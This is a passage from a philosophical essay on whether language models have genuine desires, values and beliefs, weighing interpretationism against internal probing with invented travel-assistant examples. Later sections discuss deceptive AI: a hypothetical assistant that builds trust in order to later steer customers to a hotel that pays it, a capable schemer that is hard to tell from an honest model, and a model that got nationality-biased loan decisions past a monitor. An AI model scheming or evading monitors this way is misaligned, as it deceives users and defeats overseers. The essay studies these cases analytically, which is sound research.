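Removing an unpleasant state is still different from disowning a motive, since someone who takes a painkiller isn't rejecting any of her desires. To test endorsement, researchers could use steering to give the booking assistant a pull towards hotels that pay commission, let it see the effect on a few bookings, and allow it to clear the steering before the next one. They could then repeat this with a pull towards cheaper hotels. If the assistant cleared the first pull, kept the second, and cleared random steering at some rate between the two,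 it would have done something quite like what Frankfurt meant by disowning one desire and endorsing another.

### Radios and addictive drugs

Philosophers who think a good life consists in getting what one wants face a related problem. Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. Derek Parfit imagined a harmless addictive drug that causes neither pleasure nor pain, which someone could inject every morning. Becoming addicted would give a person a desire to satisfy every day, but it is hard to see how that would improve anyone's life.

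Chris Heathwood responds by distinguishing two senses of "desire". In the behavioural sense, a person wants whatever she is disposed to try to get. In the other sense, she wants what she is genuinely attracted to. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a language agent might count as genuinely attracted to an action when its disposition to perform it comes from reasoning about how to achieve its basic goals. Addiction and rote habit would not count, because neither involves reasoning towards an aim.

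The proposal handles Quinn's case only if the man reaches for the switch without thinking. If he also finds an extension lead when the radio is unplugged, he is reasoning about how to get the radio on. To exclude him then, we would need an independent way to show that having radios on isn't one of his basic goals, which was the original question. The proposal also has trouble counting unreflective virtue, such as the shop assistant's unthinking honesty about the kettle, as a value.

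*AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* argues that several existing accounts of genuine desire fit people's judgments about such cases poorly, and that two new accounts fit them better. Both new accounts imply that AI systems can have genuine desires if they can have desires at all. An account that tied genuine desire to conscious experience might exclude every system that isn't conscious, however well integrated its states were.

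### How much integration is enough?

Requiring full coherence would be too strict, because people don't have it. Someone may be scrupulously honest at work but cheat at cards with her family, or give generously to strangers but resent lending money to her brother. Shea regards substantial incoherence as normal in human action. Cheating at cards may show that a person's concern for honesty is narrow or weak, but it doesn't show that she has none.

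Requiring endorsement would exclude even more. The rats that stopped pressing for spoiled pellets presumably had no view about whether they ought to want pellets. Frankfurt called creatures without such views wantons, and counted animals and young children among them. The working sense of "value" doesn't require endorsement, and a rat's liking for sucrose seems to fit it, though one could accept that rats only want things and never value them. Endorsement is better understood as a feature of some values than as a requirement for all of them.

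Requiring only connections to beliefs has the opposite fault, because a heuristic can have many connections. For example, years of corrections could turn "pick the lowest fare" into a rule that adds suitcase charges, converts currencies, allows for refunds and accepts an extra €30 to save an hour. The rule would then respond to beliefs about cost and trade money against time at a stable rate. In almost every booking, it would lead to the same flights as a concern for the user's money.

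The two could still differ when the assistant learns something no correction covers. Suppose the user has a €200 airline credit that expires tonight and that she can't use for anything else. The credit would cover a €190 flight, while a €150 flight with another airline would cost her €150. If the assistant were guided by a concern for her money, it would choose the first flight as soon as it understood the credit, but if it were following the rule, it would keep choosing the second until somebody added a correction for expiring credits.

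## Should values be attributed to single representations at all?

With the expiring credit, researchers could tell a concern for the user's money from a much-corrected rule by what the assistant books, without looking inside it. Some philosophers think researchers should look for all values this way. They think a value belongs to a whole system, so they would expect a search for a single internal state that is the value to count too many things as values.

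### Making sense of a whole system

According to interpretationism, which goes back to Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, a system has the beliefs and values that make the best sense of its whole pattern of behaviour. Davidson argued that an interpreter must assume that people are mostly rational and mostly right about the world. Dennett put more weight on prediction. He held in *Intentional Systems* (1971) that something counts as having beliefs and desires only relative to someone's strategy for explaining and predicting its behaviour.

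Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply the view to language models in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). They define a system as having particular beliefs and desires exactly when we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* starts from this definition.

A value needn't correspond to any one part of the system. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may find each attack separately by searching through possible moves, so it can have this tendency even if nothing in it represents discovered attacks, and an opponent can still plan around the tendency.

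An interpretationist would look for the values and beliefs that make the best sense of the booking assistant's bookings, warnings and questions over many trips, rather than ask which of the five states that caused its choice are values. She would probably find a concern for the budget and a belief about the delay, but no preference for options at the top of a list.

Values can still have effects on this view. Davidson also argued that a person's reasons cause their actions, a position that Rajcic and Søgaard contrast with Dennett's. An interpretationist can accept this and deny only that each value is a separate component. Gemma's choices hardly changed when researchers deleted its preference vector, which is consistent with interpretationism but also with the network storing a value in several places.

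### The case for language models

If Goldstein and Lederman's definition is right, the case that language models have beliefs and desires is fairly direct. People already predict these models by attributing beliefs and aims to them. For example, a programmer might notice that the model thinks the project uses one tool when it uses another, correct the prompt, and get the right code. The definition also doesn't require much of a system. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have attitudes such as beliefs and desires, and doesn't require consciousness.

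*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* tested the belief half of the definition. Models answered 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, including kidney disease screening. Some questions asked how likely the disease was, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. The researchers used some of the answers to infer one number per case, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the held-out answers. For the most capable models, this number ranked pairs of held-out answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time.

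The other half concerns what a model is trying to achieve. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked models for probabilities and decisions in four areas of medical diagnosis, then worked out which costs would best explain the decisions. A simple invented case shows the principle. Let p be the chance that a patient is ill. A model that minimises expected cost should order a test when:

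p × cost of a missed illness > (1 − p) × cost of a needless test

If the model starts ordering tests when the probability of illness reaches 10%, the expected harms of testing and not testing are equal at that point, so it treats a missed illness as 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 times as bad as a needless test. Yamin and colleagues found that many models' decisions were fairly coherent. But the models were often poor at describing the preferences their decisions implied, and at adopting different ones when a user asked.

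The coherence supports interpretationism's claim that such descriptions are useful. It doesn't show that the model weighs one harm against another, since a memorised rule to test everyone above 10% would imply the same ratio of 9. An interpretationist might reply that a model with such a rule would keep testing people even if the test became dangerous, so its wider behaviour would reveal the rule.

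It is also unclear whose behaviour has to make sense. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* sampled several lines of reasoning about the same case from each of two models and asked for probabilities after each one. Which line of reasoning a model had followed explained about half the variation in its answers. So interpretationists have to decide whether values belong to the model, a persona or a single conversation.

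### Belief or acceptance?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue against the usual way of finding attitudes inside a network. Researchers list what a belief, desire or intention is supposed to do, find a representation that does those things, and conclude that the representation is that attitude. One such list for beliefs requires the state to be mostly accurate, fit with the system's other beliefs, occur across topics and guide behaviour.

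But another attitude, acceptance, could do the same things. In Michael Bratman's sense, to accept something is to treat it as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. For example, a traveller who thinks her train will probably be on time plans as if it will be late on the day of a job interview, but not when she is meeting a friend for coffee. Her evidence about the train is the same on both days, and only the stakes differ.

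A belief should change with the evidence and stay the same when only the stakes change. Researchers therefore have to vary both the evidence and the stakes to find out whether a model believes something or merely accepts it. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can distinguish the two, because a probe learns whether a state correlates with labels such as "true" and "false", and both attitudes could match those labels. Requiring the state to occur across topics doesn't help if the stakes are the same in every topic.

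Their argument is about belief, but it can be extended to values. Suppose an invented travel assistant never books non-refundable tickets. It may care about its customers' money, or it may merely follow the agency's policy. In an ordinary booking, the state behind its refusal would guide behaviour, fit with its other states and pass a patching test under either explanation. Other situations would separate the two:

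| Situation | If it cares about customers' money | If it merely follows the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary booking | Refuses the non-refundable ticket | Refuses it |
| Insurance would repay the full fare | Books it if it is cheaper | Refuses it |
| The agency drops the policy | Still avoids it when plans are uncertain | Books whatever the customer picks |
| A hotel wants a deposit, which the policy doesn't mention | Warns the customer | Says nothing |

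A third possibility is that the assistant values obeying the agency. It would then behave like the policy follower in all four situations, so researchers would need other situations to distinguish the two, such as one with a forged instruction or one where the assistant has a chance to find out what the agency wants.

Researchers could still study a model's internal states, for example by patching the same state in all four situations and checking whether its effect changes as a concern for money should. Friedman and Duede accept that research on internal mechanisms is worthwhile, though they think the study of behaviour across contexts should lead. In one of their examples, neuroscientists had studied how certain fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. They then watched the fish hunt and learned that prey produce signals covering a much smaller area. When they tested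 these signals, they found an internal filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

### Cheese, this cheese, or an end to hunger

Rajcic and Søgaard think that neither behaviour nor internal activity can settle which goal a system has. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want cheese, this particular piece, or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter can rule out some of these goals by swapping the cheese for another food, but one can always add a condition to the description of a goal and ask whether the system has the longer version or the shorter one. Rajcic and Søgaard call this the demarcation problem.

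The problem remains when researchers look for goals inside the network. To train a probe to detect a goal, a researcher must first label the training examples, which requires deciding what counts as having that goal. Part of the goal may also lie outside the system. A mouse that searches for something yellow may be after cheese, even if nothing in its head distinguishes cheese from other yellow things.

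Different networks can also pursue the same goal in different ways. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against finding values in a language model, because these probes used the raw weights of separate networks, while Gilg and colleagues' more successful probes used the activity of a single network.

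Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research in which mice's brains tracked progress through a task instead of representing its goal. This is a reason not to expect every goal to have its own representation. The mice's brain activity resembles the direction in Qwen that tracks whether an approach is working.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that several interpretations can be equally valid. But uncertainty about the details needn't make every attribution arbitrary. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who has left a keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether he believes it is on the bed or in the cupboard, but he clearly doesn't believe it is at the office. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether an assistant cares about the fare or the cost of the whole trip, but it may still be wrong to say that it cares about neither.

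Disagreement over how many mental states to attribute to models at all is harder to dismiss. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, notes that if people wrote what language models write, we would assume they wanted to help. But Frankish finds that even a generous reading gives the models few mental states and only one type of intentional action. On that reading, they would have hardly any values.

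### What behaviour can leave open

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives a classic argument for looking inside a system as well as at its behaviour. Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up stored replies. Such a table could match any finite set of behaviour. If 20 yes-or-no facts settle each booking, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible situations. A table that stored the right choice for each would behave exactly like an assistant that cares about the budget, but it would not make any choice in order to save money.

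An interpretationist can point out that the table has no entry for a new fact, such as an expiring credit. Each added yes-or-no fact doubles the size of the table, so 100 would require about 10³⁰ entries. If a system of ordinary size keeps choosing sensibly in unfamiliar situations, it must be doing something more general than looking up answers. The table is a more serious worry for narrow tests, where a model could have memorised all the relevant cases.

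The example also illustrates a limit on what searching inside a system can achieve. Smith and colleagues use it to show that some of a system's answers might be deceptive by outside standards even though its internal states share no pattern that a detector could find. Still, someone who opened the table would learn that it never compares prices, which they could not have told from its behaviour.

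Hidden aims are a more practical concern. Suppose two assistants recommend the same good hotels all year. One cares about its customers, while the other is building their trust so it can later send them to a hotel that pays it. Smith and colleagues report a common argument that a sufficiently capable schemer would be very hard to tell apart from an honest model by its behaviour.

The two assistants still differ in what they would do if they were sure that nobody was checking. An interpretationist can therefore say that they have different values, but their behaviour will reveal this only in a situation that convinces the second assistant that nobody is checking. Evidence from inside the models might reveal the difference sooner. Friedman and Duede quote Goldstein and Levinstein as saying that behavioural evidence is more limited for language models than for humans, but that we have "perfect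 internal access" to the models.

An interpretationist can use that access, because an internal state can be evidence of what a system would do without being the value itself. Smith and colleagues take a similar view of belief, attributing one to a model to the extent that doing so predicts its behaviour. They say an explicit representation is perhaps enough for a belief but not necessary.

### Two unknowns

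Smith and colleagues also explain why goals are hard to infer from behaviour alone. Knowing any two of a system's beliefs, goals and behaviour helps to work out the third. We can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or mates, and infer its beliefs from what it does. With language models, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain, so different combinations of the two can explain the same action.

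For example, Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in its prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model. If Gemini then says it is Qwen, it may believe it is Gemini and want to mislead the user, or believe it is Qwen and want to tell the truth. Gemini was very hard to talk out of the claim, and telling it to "pretend" didn't have the same effect. When the prompt instead set up an implausible fictional scenario, a request to stop roleplaying almost always made Gemini give its real identity. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the first prompt had changed its beliefs.

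The same problem arises when researchers use a model's medical decisions to infer how heavily it weighs different errors. Suppose the model that orders tests once it states a 10% chance of illness is acting on a belief of 20%. It then treats a missed illness as 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 times as bad as a needless test, not 9 times. Researchers can check for this by telling the model to test above a given probability and seeing at what stated probability it starts ordering tests. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, the strongest of the three models shown in detail switched closest to the thresholds it was given, so weights inferred from the weaker models' stated probabilities would be less reliable.

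### An end for every habit

Interpretationism avoids the original form of overgeneration, since causing a choice isn't enough to make a state a value. But it still allows trivial values, because an interpreter can always suppose that a rat likes pressing levers or that a model likes first options. Stephen Stich explains in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) that, on Dennett's view, any object counts as an intentional system if treating it as one is useful for predicting what it does.

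*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* addresses a version of this problem. A single number can encode any behaviour if it can be related to a model's answers in any way. The researchers therefore allowed only simple relations, in which a higher degree of belief always made a given action more likely. Without a similar restriction on values, an interpreter could explain every exception by adding another preference. For instance, weaker models often needed a higher probability before acting when the prompt presented the decision as a bet, even though the payoffs were equivalent. The wording might have caused this, or the models might be averse to risk or to gambling.

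A reasonable restriction is that a supposed value must predict more than the habit does. If a model dislikes gambling, it should avoid a bet even when the prompt doesn't call it one, and perhaps give up something to get out of it. This restriction would exclude most habits, but it is stricter than Goldstein and Lederman's definition, which requires only that the rational explanation predict well enough. It also reintroduces the tests of flexibility and devaluation, now applied to the whole system.

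Smith and colleagues discuss a model that was rewarded in training for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe other applicants more critically, and a second copy of it used the summaries to make the loan decisions. We could interpret this as a plan to get biased decisions past the monitor, or as a reflex to criticise some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely because the training was so narrow.

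To test this, researchers could tell the model that the second copy now rejects any applicant whose summary is favourable. If it wanted the biased decisions, it should start praising the applicants it used to criticise. If it went on criticising them, an interpreter could still say that it had wanted to criticise them all along, but that explanation would add no predictions to those we could already make by calling the behaviour a reflex.
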